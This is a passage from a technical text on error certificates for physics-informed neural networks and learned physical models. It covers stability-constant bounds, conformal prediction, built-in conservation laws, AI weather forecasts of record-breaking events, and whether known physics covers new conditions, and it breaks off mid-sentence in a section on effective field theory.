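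$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le L\,D+|r(t)|.$$

Multiplying by $e^{-Lt}$ turns this into

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-Lt}D\right)\le e^{-Lt}|r(t)|,$$

and integrating from time 0 to time $t$ gives the certificate:

$$D(t)\le e^{Lt}D(0)+\int_0^t e^{L(t-s)}\,|r(s)|\,ds.$$

The first term is the initial error after it has grown for time $t$. The integral adds up the errors that the residual introduces at each moment $s$, each of which has had time $t-s$ to grow.

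### The stability constant

The stability constant $L$ limits how fast two solutions of the same equation can move apart. If $L$ is negative, the solutions must move closer together.

Its sign matters enormously. If the predictor starts at the right value and its residual never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the certificate becomes

$$D(t)\le\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{Lt}-1}{L}.$$

With a residual of $10^{-6}$ and $L=1$, the error is at most about 0.02 at $t=10$, but the bound reaches about 485 at $t=20$. The error really is that large for $du/dt=u$ with a constant residual, so the bound isn't loose. With $L=-1$, the error stays below $10^{-6}$ forever. Reducing the residual doesn't help much when $L=1$, since cutting it to a tenth extends the useful forecast by only about 2.3 units of time.

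For the water-cooled machine part, $f(T)=(P-k(T-T_w))/C$, which has slope $-k/C$. With $k$ at 0.83 kilowatts per degree and $C$ at 50 kilojoules per degree, $L$ is about −1/60 per second. A predictor that starts at the right temperature and has a residual of at most 0.01 degrees per second therefore stays within 0.6 degrees of the exact solution. This holds at 50 kilowatts as well as at 10. The bound uses a limit on the slope of $f$, which is a known formula, whereas the earlier extension to 50 kilowatts required a limit on the slope of the model's error, which nobody could write down.

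Some equations have no single $L$ that works everywhere. If $du/dt=u^2$, the slope of $f$ is $2u$, which has no upper limit, and a solution that starts at 1 reaches infinity at $t=1$. An engineer could use $L=20$ as long as $u$ stays between 0 and 10. The certificate then has to show that the exact solution also stays in that range. It can do this if the predicted curve, widened by the error bound, never reaches the edge of the range. The same kind of margin argument showed that the steel in a building stayed within its tested strains.

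### Physics missing from the equation

The derivation assumed that the world obeys the equation. Suppose instead that it obeys $du/dt=f(u)+\delta(t)$, where $\delta$ is everything the equation omits or gets wrong, such as an inaccurate closure. The same steps give

$$D(t)\le e^{Lt}D(0)+\int_0^t e^{L(t-s)}\left(|r(s)|+|\delta(s)|\right)ds.$$

The missing physics, $\delta$, appears alongside the residual and grows just as fast. But the residual is calculated from only $\hat u$ and $f$, so it is the same whether $\delta$ is zero or very large, and no other calculation on the model can measure $\delta$ either.

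Suppose the machine part's cooling coefficient is really 0.70 at high temperatures instead of 0.83. At 50 kilowatts the part settles at 109 °C and the water boils, while the equation's solution settles at 98 °C. The predictor is still within 0.6 degrees of that solution, as the certificate guarantees. At 109 °C, $\delta$ is about 0.19 degrees per second, and multiplying it by 60 seconds gives the 11-degree difference between the two temperatures.

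The formula is still useful to someone who can bound $\delta$ in another way. If a test on a heated plate showed that $k$ is within 1% of its assumed value up to 100 °C, $\delta$ would add only about 0.6 degrees. A prediction of 98 °C would then guarantee a true temperature below 100 °C. Without such a test, the certificate covers only the numerical error, which is not the error that matters most where there are no data.

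McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, demonstrated the problem by deliberately giving networks the wrong equation. Physics-informed networks train on the residual at many sample points, so they learn to solve whichever equation their developers supply. In one test, the networks predicted the flow in a box of fluid with a sliding lid. McShannon and Dietrich changed the fluid's viscosity by setting the Reynolds number 5 to 100% away from its intended value of 400. The resulting flows differed from the correctly specified network's by 26 to 71%. The training loss, which measures how badly a network violates its equation and boundary conditions, did not reveal these differences. It was between 0.0071 and 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct equation. Some of the difference in flow probably came from unfinished training.

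They also worked out how to recover the coefficient that a trained network has absorbed. If the residual has the form $A-\nu B$, where $\nu$ is the coefficient, the value that best fits the network's output is

$$\hat\nu=\frac{A^{\top}B}{B^{\top}B}.$$

For networks trained at a Reynolds number of 150 but documented as 100, the formula returned 149 to 152. On another equation, the audit caught every error of 2% or more and raised a false alarm for 3 of 300 correct networks. The audit is a good way to catch typing mistakes and mixed-up units. But because it compares the network with its documentation, it can't catch the error if an engineer believes the wrong viscosity and uses it in both the training and the documentation.

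*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) observes that most physics-informed methods for learning to solve families of equations assume the equations are accurate. The paper instead trains a correction for inaccuracies in the equations, and this substantially reduced the error in tests on fluids and rubber-like solids. But training the correction requires data.

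### Certified physics-informed networks

The certificate is old mathematics, but *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) applied it to physics-informed networks. Its main theorem uses the ordinary Lipschitz constant, which limits the steepness of $f$ in either direction and so can't be negative. For linear equations, the paper also proves a version that allows negative values. One test was $dx/dt=-2x$, where the Lipschitz constant is 2 but the solutions converge at a rate of 2. Over the test's two units of time, the ordinary version could multiply a constant residual by up to 27, and the linear version by less than 0.5. The linear version's bound was only slightly above the true error.

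They then tried a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. The bound held throughout the four-second run, but they restarted it every 0.08 seconds, at each change in the cart's acceleration. For equations with a large $L$, Hillebrecht and Unger suggest using observations to restart the bound before it grows too large. That may work for a controller monitoring a real machine, but a planner has no observations of the future. They also warn that an $L$ estimated from samples can be too small, like any slope limit measured from data. Deriving $L$ from the formula avoids this.

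Later that year, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in a second paper titled *Certified machine learning*, extended the method to equations for quantities that vary in space as well as time. Four tests show how much the tightness varies:

- For heat spreading along a rod, using the fact that differences die away made the bound 2.25 times tighter by the end of the run.
- For a substance carried along by a steady flow, they trained the network on times from 0 to 4 and tested it up to 8. The bound stayed above the true error throughout, although both the error and the overestimate grew after time 4.
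- For a simple two-dimensional flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, the bound was about 100 times the true error. It was also no longer guaranteed, because the network conserved the fluid's volume only approximately.
- For the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes certain waves, one version of the bound needs an extra constant. They estimated from simulations that it is at least 164, whereas a guarantee needs a number that the constant can't exceed.

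The flow test that ran to time 8 is the most encouraging for regimes without data, because the bound depended only on the equation still being true, whether or not the network had seen similar cases.

A large upper bound can come from a poor network or a loose calculation, so Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, also derived lower bounds. They replaced the Lipschitz constant with a one-sided constant, which includes only motion that separates two solutions. In a spinning system, for example, two solutions can move quickly without getting further apart, but the Lipschitz constant still includes the spinning as possible separation. The table gives the error at the end of each run.

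| Test | True error | Upper bound, one-sided constant | Upper bound, Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with rotation | 0.0386 | 0.0601 | 22.7 |
| 96 quantities decaying at very different rates | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | $6.5\times10^{-5}$ | Too large to plot |
| Growing oscillation | 0.00057 | 0.023 | 57 million |

In the rotation test the lower bound was 0.0330, so the two bounds confined the error to a narrow range. In the decay test the lower bound was about two-thirds of the true error, while the upper bound was more than 5,000 times the true error, though still tiny. Huseynov and colleagues also used the upper bound as a training target for the growing oscillation. The final error was about an eighth of the error after ordinary further training.

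Lower bounds are harder to get than upper bounds. A simple one works best when solutions move apart and the network starts with a noticeable error. If the network starts with no error, this bound is zero, and an alternative bound covers only linear equations.

### From sample points to every point

The certificate needs the residual at all times and places, but training checks it at only a finite number of points. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, proved that such checks can't certify the solution anywhere else. As in the earlier proof that observations alone can't bound a model's error, adding a smooth bump between the sample points can change the prediction there without changing the loss.

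Their remedy is to convert the prediction into values on a mesh of small triangles or similar pieces, as conventional engineering software does. A fixed rule then determines the values in between, so they can't contain hidden bumps. The certificate adds a bound on the distance from the prediction to the best answer the mesh system can give and a bound on the distance from that answer to the exact solution. They made the second bound fully computable for one class of one-dimensional problems. They acknowledge that for a single linear problem, correcting the network exactly just reproduces the conventional solution. The network is more useful when engineers need approximate answers for many loads or shapes.

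Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, instead bound the residual over the whole region directly. A neural operator takes a function as input, such as the heat supplied at each point of a rod, and returns another, such as the temperature. To show what a grid can miss, they give two inputs that agree at all eight grid points but differ in between, and the operator's outputs differ by 0.1 everywhere. Their method carries upper and lower limits on the function and its derivatives through every layer of the network, and includes a proven limit on the error of each integral.

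A stability constant then converts the residual into an error. For steady heat flow in a rod of length $\ell$ with fixed temperatures at its ends, in suitable units, the equation is $-u''=a$ and the bound is

$$\text{error}\le\frac{\ell^2}{8}\times\text{residual}+\text{error at the ends}.$$

A residual of 0.01 contributes at most 0.00125 to the error if $\ell=1$ and 0.125 if $\ell=10$. For waves, the same residual can allow a larger error near resonance, because the equation multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ by $1/(\omega^2-\kappa^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the system's own frequency. If $\omega^2$ is 100 and $\kappa^2$ is 99.99, a residual of 0.01 at that frequency can mean an error of 1.

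Hsiang and colleagues certified errors of this kind for three standard equations. They also applied the method to a global weather model with 572.5 million parameters, bounding the highest temperature it predicts anywhere in a region. That is impressive for so large a network, but the bound applies only to the model's prediction, and the actual temperature can exceed it.

Other researchers have made certificates less dependent on how the solution was produced. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, proved that a network's solutions converge to the true solution as the residual vanishes, as long as they stay within a suitably restricted set. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, treat the solver as a black box. To handle an awkward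 shape, they calculate an upper bound using a simpler shape that encloses it and a lower bound using a simpler shape inside it. For steady heat flow, the stability constant in their upper bound is one divided by the lowest conductivity in the material. A certificate can therefore depend on a measured property through both the equation and the constant, and both are in doubt if nobody has measured the material.

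### Data-free conformal prediction

Stability constants can be hard to find for complicated equations. Conformal prediction doesn't need them and gives a statistical guarantee instead. Suppose that developers have 99 test cases with known answers and record the model's error on each. There is then at least a 90% probability that the error on a new case will be no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. The guarantee holds for any model, but the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means drawn from the same source in no particular order.

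Producing each known answer can take a long simulation. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by replacing the error with the residual. The exact solution has a residual of zero, so the method works without calculating that solution. They tested it on waves, fluid flow, electrically conducting fluids, and the plasma and magnetic fields in fusion reactors. The measured coverage matched or came close to the intended level.

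As Gopakumar and colleagues state clearly, the guarantee applies to the residual, so 90% of new predictions will violate the equation by no more than the calculated amount. It doesn't limit how far those predictions are from the truth. Bounding that distance would again take something like a stability constant, and with $L=1$ a residual of $10^{-6}$ can still mean an error of 485. A still surface satisfies the wave equation exactly, so a check on the equation alone can't reject a network that predicts stillness when there should be waves. The check has to include the initial and boundary conditions too, which Gopakumar and colleagues explore only briefly.

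The label "data-free" also overstates how well the method handles new conditions. The method needs no solved examples, but the starting conditions it is applied to must still be exchangeable with those used in calibration. An AI that searches for unusual plans would violate that requirement. Gopakumar and colleagues also propose using the method to pick out suspicious predictions and send them to a slower conventional solver, and it seems better suited to that. One of their plasma models runs about a million times faster than such a solver, so even a rough filter could save a lot of computing.

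### A withdrawn theorem about chained models

Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, uses the residual differently. Chin's intervals cover the solution itself, and they widen where the prediction violates the equation:

$$\hat u\pm q\,(1+\lambda|r|).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the residual matters, and $q$ comes from calibration on cases with known answers. Coverage was between 89% and 91% in six kinds of problem, against a target of 90%. The method needs those known answers, so it lacks the main advantage of the data-free version.

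The first version of the paper, in June 2026, also contained a theorem about models in a chain, where one network predicts a temperature and the next uses it to predict how a structure deforms. Calibration tests each network on correct inputs, but in use the later network receives the earlier one's predictions. The theorem claimed to bound the resulting loss of coverage by how much the overall distribution of inputs had changed. Chin withdrew the theorem in the next version after counterexamples were found.

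In one of them, $x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and each network should return its input. The first network returns $3-x$ instead. Its outputs are also spread evenly between 1 and 2, so the distribution of inputs to the second network is unchanged, and the theorem implies no loss of coverage. But when $x$ is 1.1, the second network receives 1.9. It made no errors in calibration, so it reports 1.9 with an interval of zero width, although the correct answer is 1.1. The interval contains the correct answer only when $x$ is exactly 1.5.

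Chin also reran the experiment on chained networks. The original test added random noise of about the right size to the inputs, and coverage at the last stage fell by 5.7 percentage points. When Chin instead gave the last network the temperature network's actual predictions, coverage fell from 84.9% to 26.7%. The real errors were concentrated in particular places, which random noise did not reproduce.

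The corrected theorem also requires that a small change in a stage's input only slightly change the probabilities of its possible outcomes. The counterexample fails this condition. So do most deterministic equations, because even a tiny change in the input moves all the probability from one exact answer to another.

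## What experiments show when physical laws are built into learned models

A certificate checks a finished prediction against an equation. Developers can also build a physical law into a learned model before training, for example by making every prediction conserve energy. They hope this will make the model more accurate in conditions missing from its training data.

A prediction can obey a physical law and still be inaccurate. Suppose 50 kilowatts are entering the water-cooled machine part, and a learned model predicts that 20 of them flow out to the water and 30 warm the part, when in fact 10 flow out and 40 warm it. The model conserves energy exactly, because its two flows add up to 50, but it predicts that the part is warming by 0.6 degrees per second when the true rate is 0.8. A model with a small average error can also be badly wrong in the one case that matters. An experiment may therefore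 show that a model's output is physically consistent, or that its average error is lower, without establishing the limit on its worst error that a safety proof needs.

### How ordinary networks behave outside their data

A network's predictions outside the range of its data depend on how its developers built it, because the data don't determine what happens there. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that the output of a common kind of network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the data. Each unit applies a function that levels off, such as tanh (tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(5) is 0.9999), and far enough from the data every unit has levelled off. A constant output is wrong for a vibrating string or an orbiting planet.

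In one test on a sine wave, a standard network had a mean squared error of 1.172 outside the training range, whereas always guessing zero would score at most 1. A network that combined parts of different depths scored 0.082, but its error was about four times the standard network's when extrapolating the tanh function. On electricity data, its advantage shrank from 23% to about 1% as the forecast window grew. Changing the architecture helps when the new one suits the problem, and physical laws are one source of information about which architecture will.

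### Three simulated worlds with known laws

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, tested how much physics developers have to supply and how much a network can learn for itself. They simulated three systems:

- charged particles on a ring, exchanging energy with 16 electromagnetic waves
- charged particles moving through electric and magnetic fields on a 64-by-64 grid
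- a shallow layer of water.

Before training, the researchers checked that each simulator conserved the quantities it should over 50,000 steps. They found several faults, including one in which a stationary charge was acted on by 8 to 20% of its own field. This would have acted like extra friction and spoiled the later measurements.

The models were small, with roughly 9,000 parameters, and learned only to predict the next step. Training examples lasted 500 steps for the ring and the grid and 200 for the water. The stability tests lasted 50,000 steps, which is 100 times as long as the training examples for the ring and the grid and 250 times as long as those for the water.

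Every structured model had the form

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=L\,\nabla E(z)-\sigma P^{\top}P z+B\,u(t),$$

where $z$ is the state of the system and $E$ is its energy, a function that the network learns. The developers supply the matrix $L$. The second term is friction at a rate $\sigma$, acting on the part of the state that $P$ picks out, and the third is a known outside push.

A mass on a spring shows how this divides the work. The state is the position $x$ and the momentum $p$, and the energy is $\tfrac12 kx^2+p^2/2m$. With

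$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the first term gives $dx/dt=p/m$ and $dp/dt=-kx$, which are the usual equations. $L$ is the same for every spring, while the stiffness $k$ and the mass $m$ are in $E$, where the network can learn them.

The first term cannot change the energy $E$. Its contribution to the rate of change of $E$ is $\nabla E\cdot L\nabla E$, which equals its own negative because $L^{\top}=-L$, and so must be zero. The network learns a number and squares it to get the friction rate, so the rate can't be negative.

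Wang and colleagues supplied more than $L$, including the location of the friction, the external force and the general form of the energy function. The networks learned the energy function itself, the friction rate and the strength of the interactions. One model of the ring, trained on worlds with and without friction, learned a friction rate of 0.481 where the true value was 0.5 and 0.000012 where it was zero.

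### Conserving energy without staying stable

In the first version of the ring model, the energy function could take any shape. The model fitted the training data and responded correctly to changes in the physics, but in the 50,000-step test all five independently trained copies diverged, with deviations of up to 29 million times the starting energy. Wang and colleagues found that the learned energy levelled off far from the data, much as one would expect from Dakhmouche and Gorji's theorem. The predicted state could therefore move outwards forever while the model still conserved its learned energy.

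Earlier work had already shown that obeying conservation laws does not by itself make a model accurate. In 2020 Tom Beucler and colleagues built conservation laws into networks that represent clouds and convection in climate models, and found that the networks were still unreliable in unfamiliar climates. In 2022 Nate Gruver and colleagues traced the advantage of networks with built-in energy conservation mainly to other design choices, such as modelling acceleration directly.

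Wang and colleagues fixed the divergence by requiring the energy to rise without limit in every direction, and all five copies of the model then stayed bounded. This requirement was not enough on its own. The model also had to derive the force of a field on a particle and the particle's effect on the field from the same interaction energy, as happens in reality, so that whatever energy one gains the other loses. When a network learned the two effects separately, small mismatches added energy on every cycle. That version added about nine times as much net energy per step, and four of its five copies diverged.

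The table compares the full model with an ordinary network of similar size and with a reduced version missing one built-in element. For the ring and the grid, the reduced version learns the interaction separately at each end. For the water, it learns freely how gravity affects the flow.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary network | One element removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring stays bounded for 50,000 steps | 5 of 5 copies | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
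| Ring responds correctly to reversed charge | 10 of 10 copies | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Grid responds correctly to reversed charge | 10 of 10 copies | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Error in the water after gravity rises by half | $6.8\times10^{-11}$ | 2,500 | 1.06 |

On the error scale in the bottom row, 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. The version of the water model with an error of 1.06 still stayed bounded in all five copies, and its energy drifted by less than 0.01%, so checking only its energy would not have revealed how poor its predictions were.

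The full model's worst cases were also much worse than its typical ones. On the ring, energy usually stayed within 1 to 3% of its starting value, but rare runs reached 5 to 12%, above the 5% limit the team had set in advance. Training on 67 times as many close encounters between particles didn't help. In a separate test on gravitationally attracting bodies, the learned force law matched the true one with an $R^2$ of 0.9999999, yet the worst energy deviation was 813%. These are the largest deviations observed in a finite number of runs, so even the small ones are not upper bounds.

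If the total energy rises in every direction and the model follows its equations exactly, the predicted state provably stays within a limited region. If the true state also stays there, the model's error is at most the region's width. For a clock's pendulum, this means only that the prediction and the truth are both somewhere on the swing, which is too loose a bound to be useful for most purposes.

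### Which changes a model can predict

Planners often need to know what would happen if some quantity took a value it has never had. Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a model to answer correctly. Suppose that a quantity $\theta$, such as charge or gravity, multiplies part of the true dynamics:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\theta\,g_*(z)+h_*(z).$$

The developers build the same form, $\theta\,g(z)+h(z)$, into the model. If the learned functions $g$ and $h$ equal $g_*$ and $h_*$ for every state in some region, the model has the right dynamics there for any value of $\theta$. Its predictions are correct, apart from rounding and step-size errors, until the state leaves that region.

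The machine part's equation has this form, with the power as $\theta$. Training data from a warm-up at 10 kilowatts cover temperatures from 38 to 50 °C. If the model has learned the heat capacity and the cooling law correctly over that range, it can also predict the temperature at 50 kilowatts, but only for about 13 seconds. After that, the part is hotter than 50 °C, and the model hasn't learned the cooling law at those temperatures. So the criterion, like the earlier condition on closures, allows a new power but not a new temperature.

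The experiments fit this account. On the ring, with the charge doubled, the model's error was 0.096, close to the 0.088 of a model trained at that charge. Training on a wider range of charges didn't help, presumably because it taught the model nothing about new states. On the grid, particles with reversed charge eventually moved into states unfamiliar to the model, and the error in their predicted speed grew from 4.6% after 25 steps to 36% after 200.

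The criterion also suggests where a model may fail. The team changed quantities whose role in the equations they had not built into the model, and compared its results with those of similar models that included the missing physics.

| Quantity changed | Error compared with familiar conditions | With the missing physics supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the particles on the ring | 111 times | 1.4 times |
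| Exponent in the water's pressure law | About $10^9$ times | Error of about $10^{-6}$ |
| Width of the particles on the grid | 7 times | 0.34 times |

The models that included the missing physics did well, so the altered worlds were not too hard to learn. The ratios are less informative than they look, because the water's is so large mostly due to its tiny error in familiar conditions. The errors themselves were 4.78 for the ring and 0.27 to 0.75 for the water. The grid's ratio was below the threshold of 10 that the team had set for a clear failure.

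Wang and colleagues call these failures refusals, which seems generous because the model still outputs a trajectory and doesn't mark it as wrong. The team could detect the error only by comparing the trajectory with the true simulator's, which nobody has in a regime without data. They also built a separate tool that chooses among candidate laws and can reject them all. In four sets of test worlds, it accepted a wrong law in between 2 and 24% of the worlds whose true law was not among the candidates.

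The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because a model can also extrapolate correctly if developers supply a known formula that isn't a simple multiplication. *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses physical knowledge to choose a scale on which a system's behaviour changes almost in a straight line. For example, a given torque accelerates a motor in proportion to one divided by its inertia. If the acceleration is 1 at an inertia of 1 and 0.5 at an inertia of 2, a straight line fitted to acceleration against inertia predicts zero at an inertia of 3, whereas a line fitted against one divided by inertia gives the correct value of a third. For a mechanical transmission and a gas-turbine power cycle, the model's errors were below 1% at parameter values outside the training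 set. However, the paper uses another model to predict the error and judge how far to trust an extrapolation, and that model also has to extrapolate.

### When the built-in law is false

More data can't correct a model with a false built-in law or a false symmetry. Wang and colleagues tested a false law by reversing friction so that it added energy to the ring. The true energy grew about 22,000-fold in 2,000 steps. The structured model's friction rate stayed at zero, the nearest value it could take. A version that allowed positive or negative friction rates followed the growth to within about 1%.

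Allowing the rate to take either sign also had a drawback. When the team trained that version in a world that conserves energy, three of its five copies learned a small energy source that did not exist. Rates slightly above and slightly below zero produce nearly the same data, so only the physical law could determine the sign. A built-in law helps most in cases like this, provided the developers are right about it.

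They can also misjudge what they have built in. The friction term always reduces one simple measure of energy, proportional to the square of the state, but the learned energy may have a different shape. Wang and colleagues give the example

$$E(x)=x^2+2\tanh x+2.$$

Friction pulls $x$ towards zero, so if $x$ starts at −0.5, the energy rises from 1.33 to 2. The theorem about the simple measure is still true, but it doesn't show that the model obeys the second law of thermodynamics in general.

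### Lower average error outside the training range

Physics-informed training is a looser method, because it penalises violations of an equation without ruling them out. *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The Grad–Shafranov equation describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic force. The paper's networks predict the magnetic field from four numbers that describe the plasma's shape.

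The researchers compared networks trained on solved examples, on the equation alone, and on the equation plus 100 known values for each example. They then tested the networks on 2,000 plasmas with shapes outside the training range. The table gives the average error and its standard deviation.

| Training | Familiar shapes | Shapes outside the range | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.26% ± 0.05% | 10.17% ± 14.36% | 39.8 times |
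| Equation only | 0.68% ± 0.21% | 10.37% ± 12.28% | 15.2 times |
| Both | 0.48% ± 0.07% | 4.76% ± 4.77% | 8.9 times |

The growth figures make the equation look more useful than it was by itself. Outside the range, the network trained on the equation alone was no more accurate on average than the one trained on data alone. Its error grew by a smaller factor because it started out larger. Combining the equation with data did help, halving the average error. (The rounded averages imply growth of 9.9 times for that network instead of 8.9, but the ranking doesn't change.)

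Building in the correct equation didn't help more, because training penalised violations only on familiar shapes. The equation also holds for the new shapes, but nothing forced the network to satisfy it there. Someone could still compute the residual for each new shape and try to turn it into an error bound.

Even on familiar shapes, following the equation more closely did not always make predictions more accurate. The network trained on data violated the equation by nearly four orders of magnitude more than the network trained on the equation, but its predictions were more accurate. In another test, training on 1,000 known values per example as well as the equation cut the error by more than half but increased the violation of the equation by 85%.

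The spread of the errors matters more for safety than their average. For the best network, the standard deviation outside the range was as large as the average error, so some errors must have been well above 5%. All the examples used the same closure, a formula for how pressure and current vary inside the plasma. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested other families of formula. The reference answers came from a numerical solver for the same equation, so the study doesn't test the equation against real plasma.

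The learned part can also be the closure itself. *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a standard engineering model of concrete but replaces its strength formula, which is difficult to calibrate, with a statistical one learned from tests that crush samples while pressure confines their sides. Without constraints, the learned formula worked well near the training data but broke basic physical requirements beyond them. Li and colleagues then added constraints based on how concrete is known to behave, such as getting stronger when confined. This improved accuracy, including at higher pressures than any in the training data, and narrowed the stated uncertainty.

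The narrower range is useful if confinement keeps strengthening concrete at the new pressures. If it doesn't, the constraint makes the model more confident in a wrong answer. Whether the strengthening continues depends on the material, so it can't be determined from conservation of energy.

### Error bars outside the training range

If a model's uncertainty estimates were reliable, a planner could at least use them to avoid regions where the model may be wrong. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) tested four popular methods for producing error bars on a simple curve with one input: a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves; a Bayesian neural network, which does so through the network's weights; an ensemble of networks whose training encourages them to disagree; and conformal prediction. None of the four had a physical law built in.

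Inside the training range, all four methods were close to correct, with their 95% ranges containing about 95% of new points. When the test included points outside the training range, all four clearly missed the stated percentages. Their ranges also looked different from one another, although all four methods used the same data. Haußmann and colleagues conclude that outside the training range, the ranges reflect each method's assumptions more than the observations. They add that a well-chosen Gaussian process can do better just outside the data, but choosing it well requires knowing enough about the curve.

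This was a toy problem. In a real one, a physical law might supply the missing assumption, but only if the law limits the error. Conservation of energy would not have widened the error bar on the machine part in the example at the start of this section, because the wrong prediction also conserved energy.

### Forecasting weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting offers a large-scale test on real events. Traditional forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and, as *Beyond the record* (2026) points out, those equations don't change when a temperature passes its historical record. AI weather models instead learn from a few decades of past weather, so there is good reason to worry about their forecasts of conditions outside that range.

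In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. The retrained model could no longer forecast Category 5 storms accurately, although its forecasts of global weather were about as good as before. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, which suggests that it had learned from strong storms in other oceans. This makes physical sense because moving a storm to another ocean, unlike strengthening it, is roughly a symmetry of the atmosphere.

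In *Beyond the record*, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested how well three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, forecast real events that broke local heat, cold and wind records set between 1979 and 2017. The main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did better. They took this as evidence that AI weather models are structurally limited in how far they can extrapolate.

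More recent studies challenge that conclusion, partly because of how the test worked. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 40 or 44 °C, and the record is 43. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 42. If researchers score only the days that break the record, this forecast will be two degrees too cold every time. A model that always forecast 44 would look perfect on those days, although it would be four degrees too hot on the others. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) makes a similar objection to comparing the European Centre's single forecast with AI models trained this way.

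The choice of test can reverse the ranking of AI and physics-based models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found AI models slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored forecasts on potential accuracy, roughly how informative they would be after statistical correction. On that score, GraphCast beat the European Centre's forecast for every variable, type of record and forecast length tested.

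Newer AI models avoid part of the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of likely outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* counted how often a record temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|
| European Centre, physics-based | 39–45% |
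| European Centre, with statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext2, AI | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen, AI | 11–21% |

The corrected physics-based ensemble did about as well as the AI models. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from errors that a statistical correction can remove, rather than from a general weakness of physical equations at extremes.

Results for cyclones have also improved. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three newer AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger advantage over the European Centre's ensemble near cyclones than they did globally.

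These successes are consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary somewhere else, and new records often beat old ones by a small margin. Removing every strong cyclone from the training data, by contrast, leaves a model with no examples of that kind of weather. The newer results are good evidence that AI models can predict conditions somewhat beyond the local record, but much weaker evidence that they can predict conditions with no precedent anywhere.

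The ensembles don't provide a worst case either. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records, because the count includes only days when a record occurred. But as a ceiling, the hottest WeatherNext2 forecast would have been too low for about one record in ten at best, and the hottest forecast from the uncorrected physics-based ensemble would have been too low about four times as often.

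## Does known physics cover the conditions an AI system can create?

A physical law built into a model helps only if it holds in the new conditions, and an AI system may create conditions that nobody has tested. It might run a machine hotter than anyone has before, or design a new material. If some undiscovered force mattered there, a proof based on today's physics could fail without warning.

The best reply to this worry is that physicists would already have noticed such a force. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the paper to support their view that current theories are completely accurate within certain domains.

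### Effective field theory

Carroll, a physicist, calls the known laws the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every known force except gravity, with Einstein's general relativity, and it applies where gravity is not too strong. Carroll thinks much of physics is still undiscovered, since the Core Theory doesn't explain dark matter, but claims that the undiscovered part has no noticeable effect on chemistry, biology or ordinary technology.

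Newton's law of gravity could not have supported a claim like this, because nothing in the law showed where it would stop working. Astronomers had tested it on the planets, but it might still have failed for very strong or very weak gravity, or for antimatter. It did turn out to fail for strong gravity. Carroll argues that the Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory, which specifies its own domain of validity.

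An effective theory describes physics at one scale and leaves out the finer detail. Newton could treat the planets as points without knowing what was inside them, as *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out. In quantum field theory, finer detail corresponds to higher energy, so physicists choose an energy $\Lambda$, called the cutoff, and describe only what happens below it. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson showed systematically why this works. Unknown physics above the cutoff still affects events below it, but only by changing the numbers in the theory and adding extra terms.

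Dimensional analysis limits how much those terms matter. For a simple field $\phi$, measured in units of energy, the potential energy is

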